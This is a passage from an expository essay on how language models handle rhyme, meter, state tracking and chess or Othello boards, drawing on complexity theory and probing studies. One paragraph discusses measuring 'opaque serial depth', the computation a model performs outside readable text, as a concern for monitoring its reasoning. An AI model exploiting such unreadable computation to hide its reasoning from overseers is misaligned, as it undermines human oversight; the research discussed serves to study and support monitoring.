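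Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires that a model's representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the text before it. Qwen3 14B met this standard over a short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it chose "an" because it already represented "accountant". In couplets, Qwen3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to fit it far in advance. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the two attention heads most responsible for the rhyme mattered mainly near the end of the line. A model that starts to favour a rhyme three or four words ahead can complete most couplets. Planning from the line break should matter more for words with few rhymes, since the rest of the line then has to lead to an unlikely ending.

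### Recognising other people's rhymes

Models that write smooth couplets have done surprisingly badly at finding the rhymes in existing poems. In *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026) took 100 poems in each of seven languages and had two experts mark the rhymes in each poem. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 one limerick as an example and asked them to list the rhyming words.

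They also ran RhymeTagger, a small program made to detect rhymes. It searches a collection of poetry for pairs of words that appear together at line ends more often than they would by chance, and learns from those pairs which combinations of sounds count as rhymes. Unlike the language models, it works from phonetic transcriptions.

The score, *F*₁, combines precision *P*, the share of reported rhymes that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of actual rhymes found:

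*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Each pair of lines that rhyme counts as one item to find. The first eight lines of a Petrarchan sonnet rhyme ABBAABBA, which makes six pairs of A lines and six pairs of B lines. A model that finds all the B pairs, misses all the A pairs and adds two false ones has a precision of 6/8 and a recall of 6/12, for an *F*₁ of 0.6. The table gives the two experts' agreement with each other and, for each machine, the higher of its scores against the two experts.

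| Language | Two experts | RhymeTagger | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.67 (Claude) |
| German | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.68 (GPT-4o) |
| English | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.67 (DeepSeek) |
| French | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 (Claude) |
| Italian | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 (GPT-4o) |
| Russian | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.67 (Claude) |
| Slovene | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.54 (Claude) |

The errors suggest that the models relied on spelling. They missed the rhyme between "praise" and "days", and grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which share only a final "e". They also sometimes imposed a familiar pattern. In a poem where only alternate lines rhymed, one model treated each pair of neighbouring lines as a couplet and listed "head" with "stallion".

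Language models probably have phonetic knowledge but often fail to apply it. Plecháč and colleagues attribute the models' trouble with rhyme to the lack of any phonetic representation, but that goes too far, given what McLaughlin and colleagues found in a much smaller model.

Chinese is a good test of this because its characters don't spell out their sounds letter by letter. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) first asked models for the pronunciation of 5,345 single characters, and the models generally did better than people. They then replaced the characters in four-character idioms with others that sound the same, so that 人杰地灵 became the meaningless 仁截帝聆. Native speakers recovered almost every idiom, but the models did much worse. In a test with puns, all eight models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, spotted the punning word more than 90% of the time but were far less successful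 at naming the word it sounded like.

### Rhymes to order

Models also struggle to write verse when the type of rhyme is specified. In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) asked three models for short Greek poems with a given type of rhyme. A "rich" rhyme, for example, also matches the consonant before the stressed vowel, and a "mosaic" rhyme spans more than one word, as when "grab it" rhymes with "rabbit". A program then checked every rhyming pair. Each model wrote 26 poems. Claude 3.7 got one entirely right, and GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 got none.

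In a second version, the program reported the errors and the model tried again, up to fifteen times. This raised the share of valid poems to 35% for Claude 4.5, 42% for GPT-4o and 73% for Claude 3.7. Some of the improvement must come from having more attempts. If Claude 3.7 had a 1 in 26 chance each time, fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 44% of the time without feedback. Its higher rate of 73% suggests that the error messages also helped.

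The models could sometimes rhyme in Greek despite scores near zero, because a poem also failed if it used the wrong type of rhyme. Claude 3.7, for example, wrote a rich rhyme where the task called for a plain one. Other failures didn't rhyme, such as Claude 4.5's pairing of αγαπώ (*agapó*) with ξέρω (*kséro*).

Models also struggled to name the type of an existing rhyme. The best score was 53.8%, which Claude 4.5 reached both with plain instructions and with chain of thought plus examples from a database. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 7.7% to 50% but lowered the scores of all the Llama models or left them unchanged. These percentages correspond to 26 test items, so one answer changes a score by almost four percentage points.

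The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. But the difference between writing and recognising rhyme has causes that don't depend on a particular model. A writer can choose the words, so a model with reliable rhymes for only one word in ten can fill a book with couplets by ending its lines on those words. A reader has to deal with whatever the poet chose, including half-rhymes and words whose pronunciation has changed.

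Recognising rhymes also involves many more chances for error than writing them. The 14 lines of a Shakespearean sonnet make 91 pairs, of which 7 rhyme and 84 don't. Someone who judges 95% of pairs correctly would find nearly all 7 but also report about 4 false rhymes, for an *F*₁ of only about 0.75. Training also favours writing, because models are trained to predict the last word of each line in the rhymed poems in their training text, but that text seldom includes a list of all the rhymes in a poem.

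### Safe rhymes and the quatrain habit

When ChatGPT appeared, it could suddenly write long stretches of flawless rhyme. Jan Leike of OpenAI denied that the company had done anything special to teach it to rhyme. An early user proposed that ChatGPT had mostly learned to avoid difficult rhymes. The people who rated its answers during training probably favoured rhyming poems, because they could easily tell whether a poem rhymed but would have found free verse harder to judge. A second model, trained to predict their ratings, also read text as tokens, so it could recognise only rhymes it had memorised. Training ChatGPT on that model's scores would then push it towards familiar rhymes in four-line stanzas. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

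Early on, ChatGPT wrote neat verse but couldn't explain puns it hadn't written. It gave one user six different explanations of the same pun, all wrong. In 2023, researchers tried to make GPT models write like Walt Whitman, who seldom rhymed. Even with seventeen of his poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results departed from the usual rhymed stanzas. Another group collected 5,700 poems from GPT models and found that GPT-4 could match the length of many forms, such as the fourteen lines of a sonnet. But when asked for a limerick about social commentaries, it wrote five quatrains in rhyming couplets, which the researchers considered its default style.

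The largest test so far partly supports the hypothesis. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) examines 1.1 million poems that sixteen open models wrote in fifteen forms. The most common 1% of each model's rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all its rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 human poems. The true difference is probably smaller, because most pairs occur only once in a small collection, which makes the common ones seem less dominant. The models' vocabulary was also narrow, with every model using "light" in more than 40% of its poems.

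However, Matthews and Hamilton also found that the models used many different rhymes, between 9,817 and 20,077 pairs when counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. Some of these are accidents in poems that weren't meant to rhyme. Even so, the numbers make it unlikely that chatbots know only a few stock rhymes, since the models had many more available than they normally used.

None of this shows that feedback caused the narrowing. Matthews and Hamilton tested only models that had been through the later stages of training, with no base models for comparison. Maar and colleagues compared base and tuned models and found that the tuned ones rhyme more consistently, but tuning could have taught them rhyme, improved their planning or just made them try to rhyme more often.

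A fair test would give one model the same requests for poems at each stage of training, and separately ask it to rhyme unusual words chosen by the testers. If the hypothesis is right, the share of quatrains and stock rhymes should jump after feedback training, while accuracy on the testers' words should hardly change. It would count against the hypothesis if the base model already relied as heavily on the same rhymes when it wrote rhymed verse, or if the narrowing appeared once developers trained the model on example answers, before any feedback. A large improvement on the testers' words would suggest that feedback had taught the model to rhyme. A preference for safe rhymes can't be the whole explanation, because the poems with the most similar vocabulary in Matthews and Hamilton's collection were haiku, which don't rhyme.

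### Meter

Rhyme concerns the end of a line, while meter concerns all of it. With the stressed syllables in capitals, the first line of the rabbit couplet goes:

> he SAW a CAR-rot and HAD to GRAB it

The line that Claude added goes:

> his HUN-ger was LIKE a STAR-ving RAB-bit

Both lines have ten syllables and four beats, and both end on an unstressed syllable. Most of the beats follow a single unstressed syllable, which makes the basic unit an iamb. The exceptions are "had" in the first line and "like" in the second, which each follow two. A strict metrist would object that these exceptions fall at different points in the two lines, but most readers would hear the lines as a pair.

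To write such a line, a model needs to know how many syllables each word has, which tokens don't show, and where the stress falls. A dictionary gives the stress of "carrot" but not whether "was" or "like" carries a beat, because the stress of short words depends on the words around them. The model also has to keep count along the line. At least in this case, Claude kept the meter when the ending changed. The altered line, "His hunger was a powerful habit", still has ten syllables if "powerful" has three, and a reader can give it four beats by stressing "was".

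Researchers have measured meter much less than rhyme. Matthews and Hamilton left it out, although two haiku they print, from OLMo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.2 3B, have the correct five, seven and five syllables. ChatGPT's early quatrains had strikingly regular meter. GPT-4's failed limerick also had a steady rhythm, but it was mostly iambic, whereas a limerick should be anapestic, with two unstressed syllables before each beat.

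The basic type of a Greek rhyme depends on which syllable is stressed. In the Greek tests, Claude 4.5 was right on 66% of rhymes with the stress on the last syllable, 48% with the stress on the second-to-last and 22% with the stress on the third-to-last. No other model exceeded 22% on that last group. Rhymes with earlier stress are harder because more sounds have to match, but written Greek marks the stressed vowel with an accent, so the models didn't have to work out where the stress fell. GPT-4o also got the stress wrong when writing a rhyme, placing it on the second-to-last syllable when the task called for the third-to-last. It corrected the rhyme after the checking program pointed out the mismatch.

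## How much a model can compute before each token

State tracking means keeping a correct record of a situation through a series of changes. Counting the beats in a line of verse is a small case, and following the pieces through a game of chess or one's own position through a maze is a larger one. The effect of each change depends on the changes before it, so a person works through them in order. A model that answers immediately has to process the whole series in one forward pass.

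### Layers in sequence, tokens in parallel

Each of GPT-3's ninety-six layers processes all the tokens of a prompt at the same time, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. A longer prompt therefore adds only parallel work. Each attention head makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons for *n* tokens, which is 55 for ten tokens and 500,500 for a thousand.

The serial depth of a computation is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. A model can't gain serial depth from the tokens it has already read, because results only move from lower layers to higher ones. If layer 60 computes a result at the tenth token, later tokens can use it from layer 61 on, but not in their first sixty layers. To get the result back to the first layer, the model has to output it as a token.

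Serial depth also matters to people who want to monitor what a model is thinking. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through readable text, and Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on that measure. If each written token counts as readable, the chain in a model like GPT-3 is never longer than one forward pass, however much the model writes.

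### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time. The table lists eight swaps by position and the order of the cups after each.

| Swap | Positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 | 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | C D E B A |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | A D E B C |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | A E D B C |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | A E D C B |
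| 7 | 1 and 2 | E A D C B |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | E A C D B |

A model that writes out this table needs very little computation per token. For each new line, it copies five letters from the line above and swaps two of them. Eighty swaps would take ten times as many tokens, but no single token would be much harder to produce.

Now suppose the model has to name the cup in first place immediately. If it uses at least one layer for each swap, it will run out of layers on a long enough list. It can handle longer lists by combining neighbouring swaps in parallel, before it has computed the order of the cups when those swaps begin. In the next table, each group of letters shows what the corresponding swaps would do to a row that starts as A B C D E.

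| Round | Combined swaps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2: CBEDA; 3–4: EDCBA; 5–6: ACBED; 7–8: BADCE |
| 2 | 1–4: ADEBC; 5–8: CAEBD |
| 3 | 1–8: EACDB |

In the last round, CAEBD means that the third cup moves to first place, the first to second, the fifth to third, the second to fourth and the fourth to fifth. Applying this to ADEBC gives EACDB, the same order as before. Each round halves the number of pieces, so eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows very slowly as swaps are added, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

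Some kinds of state tracking avoid even this. To work out whether a light is on after a series of flips, the model only has to count the flips, which it can do all at once, and check whether the total is odd or even. Counting doesn't work for the cups because the order of the swaps matters. Doing swap 2 before swap 1 gives EBADC instead of CBEDA.

### TC⁰ and NC¹

A cleverer method might track the cups in a fixed number of rounds, however many swaps there are. Complexity theorists study such questions with circuits, networks of simple gates that turn ones and zeros into a single one or zero. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output.

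TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Their depth is the same for inputs of every length, but the number of gates can grow polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least *k* of their inputs are 1. A gate can take any number of inputs, so a threshold gate can count a thousand in a single step. The light switch problem is in TC⁰.

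In NC¹, a gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Combining a thousand inputs takes at least ten levels of two-input gates, and combining a million takes at least twenty. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because two-input gates can compute the same result as a threshold gate by using a few levels for each doubling of the number of inputs.

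Combining swaps in rounds shows that tracking five cups is in NC¹. David Barrington proved in 1989 that it is also among the hardest problems in that class, or NC¹-complete, which means that a very simple translation turns any other problem in NC¹ into a list of shuffles. For this reason, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutation tracking to study state tracking in general. Barrington's result needs at least five objects. Theorists can break any shuffle of four cups into a few stages that each require only counting, as with the light switch, but they can't do this for five. The same algebraic fact explains why there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree.

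William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer, the type of model described so far, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and answers in one pass. Roughly, a threshold circuit of constant depth can do the additions, multiplications and comparisons in one layer, and a fixed stack of such circuits still has constant depth. Their proof assumes that the number of bits used to store each number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precise numbers than any real model uses, so adding precision doesn't remove the limit.

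The conclusion that no such model can track five cups through every possible list of swaps also depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but this is unproven. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. If the two classes were equal, a constant-depth method for tracking the cups would exist, though it might need more depth than any model in use has.

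The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026, although AI systems have settled many old questions in the field this year. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math*, lists 73 papers on theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model had produced by 7 October. Judging by their titles, none separates TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns calculations using additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this proof doesn't supply a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

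Lower bounds on ordinary circuits have been extremely weak until now. Another OpenAI proof, posted on 24 November, showed that the number of gates needed to check whether all the items in a list are different grows slightly faster than the list's length. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that all earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear. The new bound still does not come close to showing that constant depth isn't enough for the cups.

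### Chess moves and mazes as hard cases

Merrill and colleagues show that the five-cup problem can be written as a chess game. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on the next four squares, b8 to e8. Black then plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. At the end, the pieces from a8 and c8 have changed places and everything else is where it was. Similar sequences swap the other pairs, so a list of chess moves can encode any list of swaps. Working out whether the rook is back on a8 is then the same as working out whether the matching cup is back where it started.

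This proves that tracking a chessboard is NC¹-complete, but the proof ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw, and it depends on a notation that records only the starting and ending squares of each move. Chess programs communicate in such a notation, called UCI. PGN, the format of most published games, also records what kind of piece moves, which Merrill and colleagues acknowledge may make the board easier to track.

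Mazes can encode logical formulas. In a maze for "(P and Q) or R", each letter has a corridor that is open if the letter is true and blocked if it is false. The corridors for P and Q run end to end, so a walker must get through both, and the corridor for R runs beside them as an alternative. A route from start to finish exists exactly when the formula is true. Evaluating formulas is NC¹-complete, so deciding whether a given maze has a route is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹.

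In *Grid Graph Reachability Problems*, Allender, Barrington and colleagues carried out a version of this construction on a square grid. They started with one-way passages leading east and south, then proved that ordinary mazes are at least as hard. Deciding who has won a finished game of Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, is equivalent to the maze problem. Solving mazes may even be harder than any problem in NC¹. The best known upper limit on the difficulty is that a computer can solve a maze with memory that grows with the logarithm of the maze's size, which is enough to store a few positions but not a map.

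The navigation tests asked GPT-4 to write a route, which can also require deciding whether a given branch leads to the goal. A model gets a new forward pass for every step it writes, but the first step already commits it to a direction. If the route starts at a fork where only one branch leads to the goal, the model has to know which one before it writes anything, unless it can reason first or turn back later.

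### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out in 2024 how much a transformer with a fixed number of layers gains from a chain of thought. The gain depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, *n*. The table also includes their later refinement that about log *n* steps aren't enough for the cups if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
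|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Hardly more, and not the five cups |
| About *n* | Any tracking task with a fixed number of possible states |
| *n*², *n*³ or another power of *n* | Any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Five cups can be arranged in 120 orders, so a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps is enough, as in the first table. The results for *n* or more steps assume a small change to how a standard transformer rescales the numbers in its hidden states.

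Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a more direct argument. If a circuit with *T* gates solves a problem, a transformer of constant depth can solve it in about *T* steps, computing one gate per step and writing down the result. They also trained small transformers on several tasks, including composing permutations of five objects, and found that a chain of thought helped most when the model had few layers.

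Such theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model will execute every step correctly. Writing out steps removes the limit on depth, but the model must then carry out many steps reliably. If a model gets each update right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 37% chance of completing a hundred updates without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%.

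The alternative is to add layers. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can track the five cups and tell whether two points in a network are connected. To track the cups, the model only has to combine the swaps in rounds. For a maze, it can first find all pairs of squares one step apart, then those up to two, four and eight steps apart, doubling the distance each time. The shortest route on a six-by-six board can't have more than 35 steps, so six doublings are enough. This method takes a lot of parallel computation because the model has to keep track of all pairs of squares instead of one walker.

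### Depth in trained models

Merrill and colleagues also tested whether this limit affects trained models. They gave small models sequences of operations and asked for the combined result after each one. In the first task, the operations were the 60 shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The second was addition modulo 60, like minutes on a clock, where order doesn't matter. The third also had 60 possible results, and order mattered, but circuits of constant depth can solve it. For each sequence length, the researchers looked for the smallest number of layers that gave more than 90% accuracy.

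A recurrent neural network, an older design that updates a stored state after every token, needed only one layer for all three tasks at any length. The transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, both for the five objects and for the third task. The theory doesn't explain the result for the third task, which is in TC⁰. Either transformers can't express some of the solutions that constant-depth circuits can, or training doesn't find them. In practice, then, a transformer can have too few layers even for a problem in TC⁰, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

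Recurrent networks fell out of favour because they must process text one token at a time, which makes them slow to train. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that any design suited to training on a massive scale will probably have limits like the transformer's. Merrill and colleagues found the same limits in S4 and Mamba, two newer designs that look recurrent. But a modified S4 learned all three tasks with one layer, and Merrill and colleagues expect that it could still run largely in parallel. Whether it would work in a large language model is an open question.

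*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* examined transformers trained to follow permutations and found that they learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring operations, much like the rounds in the cup example. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders because every swap turns an even arrangement into an odd one or the reverse. They then narrowed down the rest by combining operations. Models that didn't use this shortcut tended to learn faster and do better on longer sequences. Transformers can therefore learn the efficient method when training rewards it directly, but ordinary text seldom does.

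### Answers without written reasoning

Large commercial models have improved a good deal at answering without a chain of thought. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on fairly easy competition mathematics, requiring them to answer immediately. He then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, and the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months across models. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the number of minutes.

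People and models don't divide a problem into the same steps. Three and a half minutes of human work may involve more steps than a single pass seems able to hold, but a model may need fewer. Someone who multiplies 17 by 18 on paper performs several operations, while a model that has seen the product many times may recall 306 in one. Better training can shorten the chain of dependent steps without adding layers.

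The chain is harder to shorten when a question joins several facts. Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, and the two facts are unlikely to appear together in its training data. GPT-4 answered about 10% of these two-step questions correctly, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. With three steps Gemini fell to 34%, and with four steps every model Greenblatt tested was at or near chance.

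He also tried giving the models meaningless extra tokens, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. Older models had gained nothing from this, but Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% on the mathematics problems. The numbers contain no interim results, so they don't add serial depth, but they do provide more positions at which the model can work in parallel, for instance by trying several approaches at once. However, he also told the model in the prompt that the numbers would give it extra space to process the problem, which may have affected how it approached the task. Describing the same numbers as a distraction would help separate the two explanations.

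Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later extended the measurement to several subjects. Without a chain of thought, the time horizon doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 182 days for models that could reason in writing, about half Redwood Research's overall figure. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning rather than more reasoning in a single pass. The comparison is rough, because Kwa and colleagues tested models as agents on software tasks, while some of Redwood Research's questions test only factual recall.

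Averages of this kind hide odd weaknesses. In the study's LessWrong comments, one reader reported that GPT-5.5, without a chain of thought, couldn't reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with a string of text. It was unreliable even for numbers below 100, where people don't need minutes to recognize the multiples.

### A board with sixty-four squares

All of these theorems concern inputs of unlimited length. For tracking chess moves, Merrill and colleagues let the list of moves grow but keep the board at its normal 64 squares, just as the number of cups stays at five. Real games, however, end. A game of forty moves a side has eighty moves in all, and combining eighty changes in pairs takes seven rounds. Even if each round used several layers, GPT-3's ninety-six layers would be enough in principle.

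For mazes, the size of the board matters more. Allender and colleagues cite an earlier result that a constant-depth circuit can solve any maze of fixed width, however long, but the depth needed increases with the width. In theory, then, a model as deep as GPT-4 could solve a six-by-six board. No theorem explains why GPT-4 moved into obstacles on such a board, or why ChatGPT tried to castle through its own bishop.

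Serial depth may still matter, because a model may not have learned a method that exists. There are too many possible inputs to memorise. Two of five cups can be swapped in ten ways, so there are 10²⁰ different lists of twenty swaps. A model therefore needs a general method, and the trained transformers needed more layers for longer lists even where a constant number should have been enough. Writing out the steps lets a model use a much simpler method. That would help to explain why GPT-4 did better on the six-by-six boards when the examples gave each new position, though the longer examples may also have made the task clearer.

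Ordinary chess games are also much easier to track than the sequences in the proof. To find out what stands on a square, a model can look for the last move that ended there, then for the last earlier move that ended on the square where that piece came from, and so on back to the starting position. Each lookup depends on the one before, so a longer chain takes more layers. Most pieces in an ordinary game move only a few times, whereas the cup-like sequences move the same few pieces hundreds of times. In PGN, a single lookup is usually enough to identify the type of piece. Captures, castling and promoted pawns complicate the search, but a model of moderate depth could track most positions this way.

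## Keeping track of a chessboard from text

Whether a chess move is legal depends on where the other pieces stand. A language model usually gets that information as text in one of two formats. PGN (Portable Game Notation) lists the moves of a game from the beginning, and FEN (Forsyth–Edwards Notation) describes a single position. The model has to work out different things from each format.

### One position in three forms

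The example is a position from the Ruy Lopez, the opening that ChatGPT followed in McShane's game. In PGN, it looks like this:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 d6 4. d4
```

The files, or columns, run from a to h and the ranks, or rows, from 1 to 8, starting at White's left-hand corner. "Nf3" moves a knight to f3, "Bb5" moves a bishop to b5, and a move without a capital letter belongs to a pawn. In FEN, the same position is:

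```
r1bqkbnr/ppp2ppp/2np4/1B2p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq d3 0 4
```

The first part goes through the ranks from the eighth down to the first, with slashes between them. Capital letters stand for White's pieces, small letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares, so "2np4" means two empty squares, a black knight, a black pawn and four more empty squares. The rest records that it is Black's turn, that neither side has lost the right to castle, and that a white pawn has just skipped over d3, which matters for a special capture called *en passant*. The last two numbers count moves. A diagram with the same letters looks like this:

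```
8  r . b q k b n r
7  p p p . . p p p
6  . . n p . . . .
5  . B . . p . . .
4  . . . P P . . .
3  . . . . . N . .
2  P P P . . P P P
1  R N B Q K . . R
   a b c d e f g h
```

| What a player needs to know | From PGN | From FEN | From the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | Count the moves | Stated | Missing |
| What stands on each square | Replay the game, including captures | Count along each rank | Visible |
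| Whether castling is still allowed | Check whether the king or rook has ever moved | Stated | Missing |
| Whether *en passant* is possible | Check the last move | Stated, apart from the capturing pawn | Missing |
| Whether the path between two squares is clear | Work out what stands on each square between them | Compare several ranks | Visible |
| Whether a move exposes the player's own king | Work out the position after the move | Work out the position after the move | Imagine the position after the move |

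### Two illegal moves in one short game

The tempting move "Nxd4", in which Black's knight on c6 takes the pawn on d4, is illegal here. The knight can reach d4, but it is pinned. White's bishop on b5 is on the same diagonal as Black's king on e8, and only the knight is between them. If the knight moves, the bishop attacks the king, and the rules forbid a move that allows this.

To find the pin, a model has to combine information from different parts of the text. In the FEN string, the diagonal consists of the second square of "1B2p3", the third of "2np4", the fourth of "ppp2ppp" and the fifth of "r1bqkbnr". The PGN doesn't mention d7 or e8, so the model has to infer that d7 is empty because its pawn moved to d6, and that the king is on e8 because it hasn't moved.

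Suppose the game continues:

```
4... exd4 5. Nxd4 Bd7 6. O-O Nxd4 7. Bxd7+ Qxd7 8. Qxd4
```

Black's bishop blocks the diagonal on move five, so Nxd4 is legal on move six. White's queen then captures the knight on d4. Black can't reply with Nc6, because the captured knight is the one that started on b8, and the other knight, on g8, can't reach c6. The move still looks natural because Black often plays it when White's queen comes to d4 early, bringing out a knight and attacking the queen. PGN marks a capture with an "x" but doesn't name the captured piece, so a model has to trace the knight from b8 to c6 to d4 to find out that it is gone.

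A player can overlook a pin even when they know where every piece stands, but they would try to move a captured knight only if they had lost track of the board.

### Asking a network where the pieces are

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 only on chess moves. They used UCI notation, which gives only a move's starting and ending squares, and made each square one token. This notation let them test a network without training a probe. They gave it the first 51 to 100 moves of a game it hadn't seen, counting both sides' moves, followed by the starting square of the next move, and checked whether the piece there could legally move to the square the network predicted.

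A network trained on 200,000 games named a legal square in 97.7% of 1,000 positions. Its score dropped to 91.9% when the prompt named a piece other than the one the player had moved. Toshniwal and colleagues trained another version with the moving piece's letter added to some of the moves, so they could ask for the location of a knight by ending the prompt with "N". This network correctly located a piece of the type that moved next in every position, and a piece of another type in 99.6%.

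They also sorted the illegal predictions by cause. The table shows how many of each kind the basic networks made in the 1,000 positions:

| Games in training | The piece can't move that way | Another piece is in the way | The player's king is left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

When trained on more games, the networks almost stopped confusing one type of piece with another. Errors that depend on several pieces at once, such as missing a pin, declined more slowly. The best network had particular trouble when the king was in check and the prompt called for another piece to move, getting 7 of 26 such cases wrong. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the networks may imitate how players in the training games avoid blocked paths and checks, without learning the general rule.

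The networks also relied on the whole game. When Toshniwal and colleagues restricted attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, the score fell from 92.9% to 86.0% for the network trained on 50,000 games, and from 97.7% to 95.8% for the one trained on 200,000. You would expect this drop if a network finds a piece by looking back for the last move that involved it.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

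A network that makes legal moves doesn't necessarily represent the board, since it could be following many small rules about which moves tend to occur together. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the hidden states of a network that plays Othello, a game in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips every line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. One move can therefore change many squares, but the game record gives only the square where the new disc went.

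Li and colleagues trained their eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each square was a token with an arbitrary number, so the network had to learn which squares are next to each other. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that begin on C5, one of four possible first moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on a test set that included those games.

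They then trained probes to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer of computation were wrong on 1.7%. When applied to an untrained network, these same probes were wrong on about 26%.

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its hidden states until the probe identified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors (wrong or missing moves) without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The adjustment worked just as well on boards that can't arise in any legal game, for which the network could not have memorised the right moves.

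Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because Othello-GPT stores discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty", the best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. They could also flip a disc by adding the probe's direction for the new owner to the hidden state at each layer, much as McLaughlin and colleagues changed Llama's rhymes. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. An unsuccessful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks some information, because the researchers may have assumed the wrong categories.

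But Othello-GPT doesn't always seem to need the complete board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these late positions, so it probably uses both the simpler rules and the board representation.

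### Deleting a piece from a chess model

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended this work to chess and to games between people. He trained a 16-layer, 50-million-parameter network on 16 million games from the website Lichess. The network read PGN one character at a time and learned only to predict the next character. Its moves were legal 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so it wasn't reproducing memorized games.

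Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of six types of piece belonging to either side. They were right for 99.6% of squares, so they made about one error in every four boards. Probes on an untrained network reached 74.7%, probably because many squares are empty or change little during a game. The trained network needed most of its layers to work out the board. The probes reached 99.6% only at layer 12 of 16, and in a smaller network they did best at layer 6 of 8.

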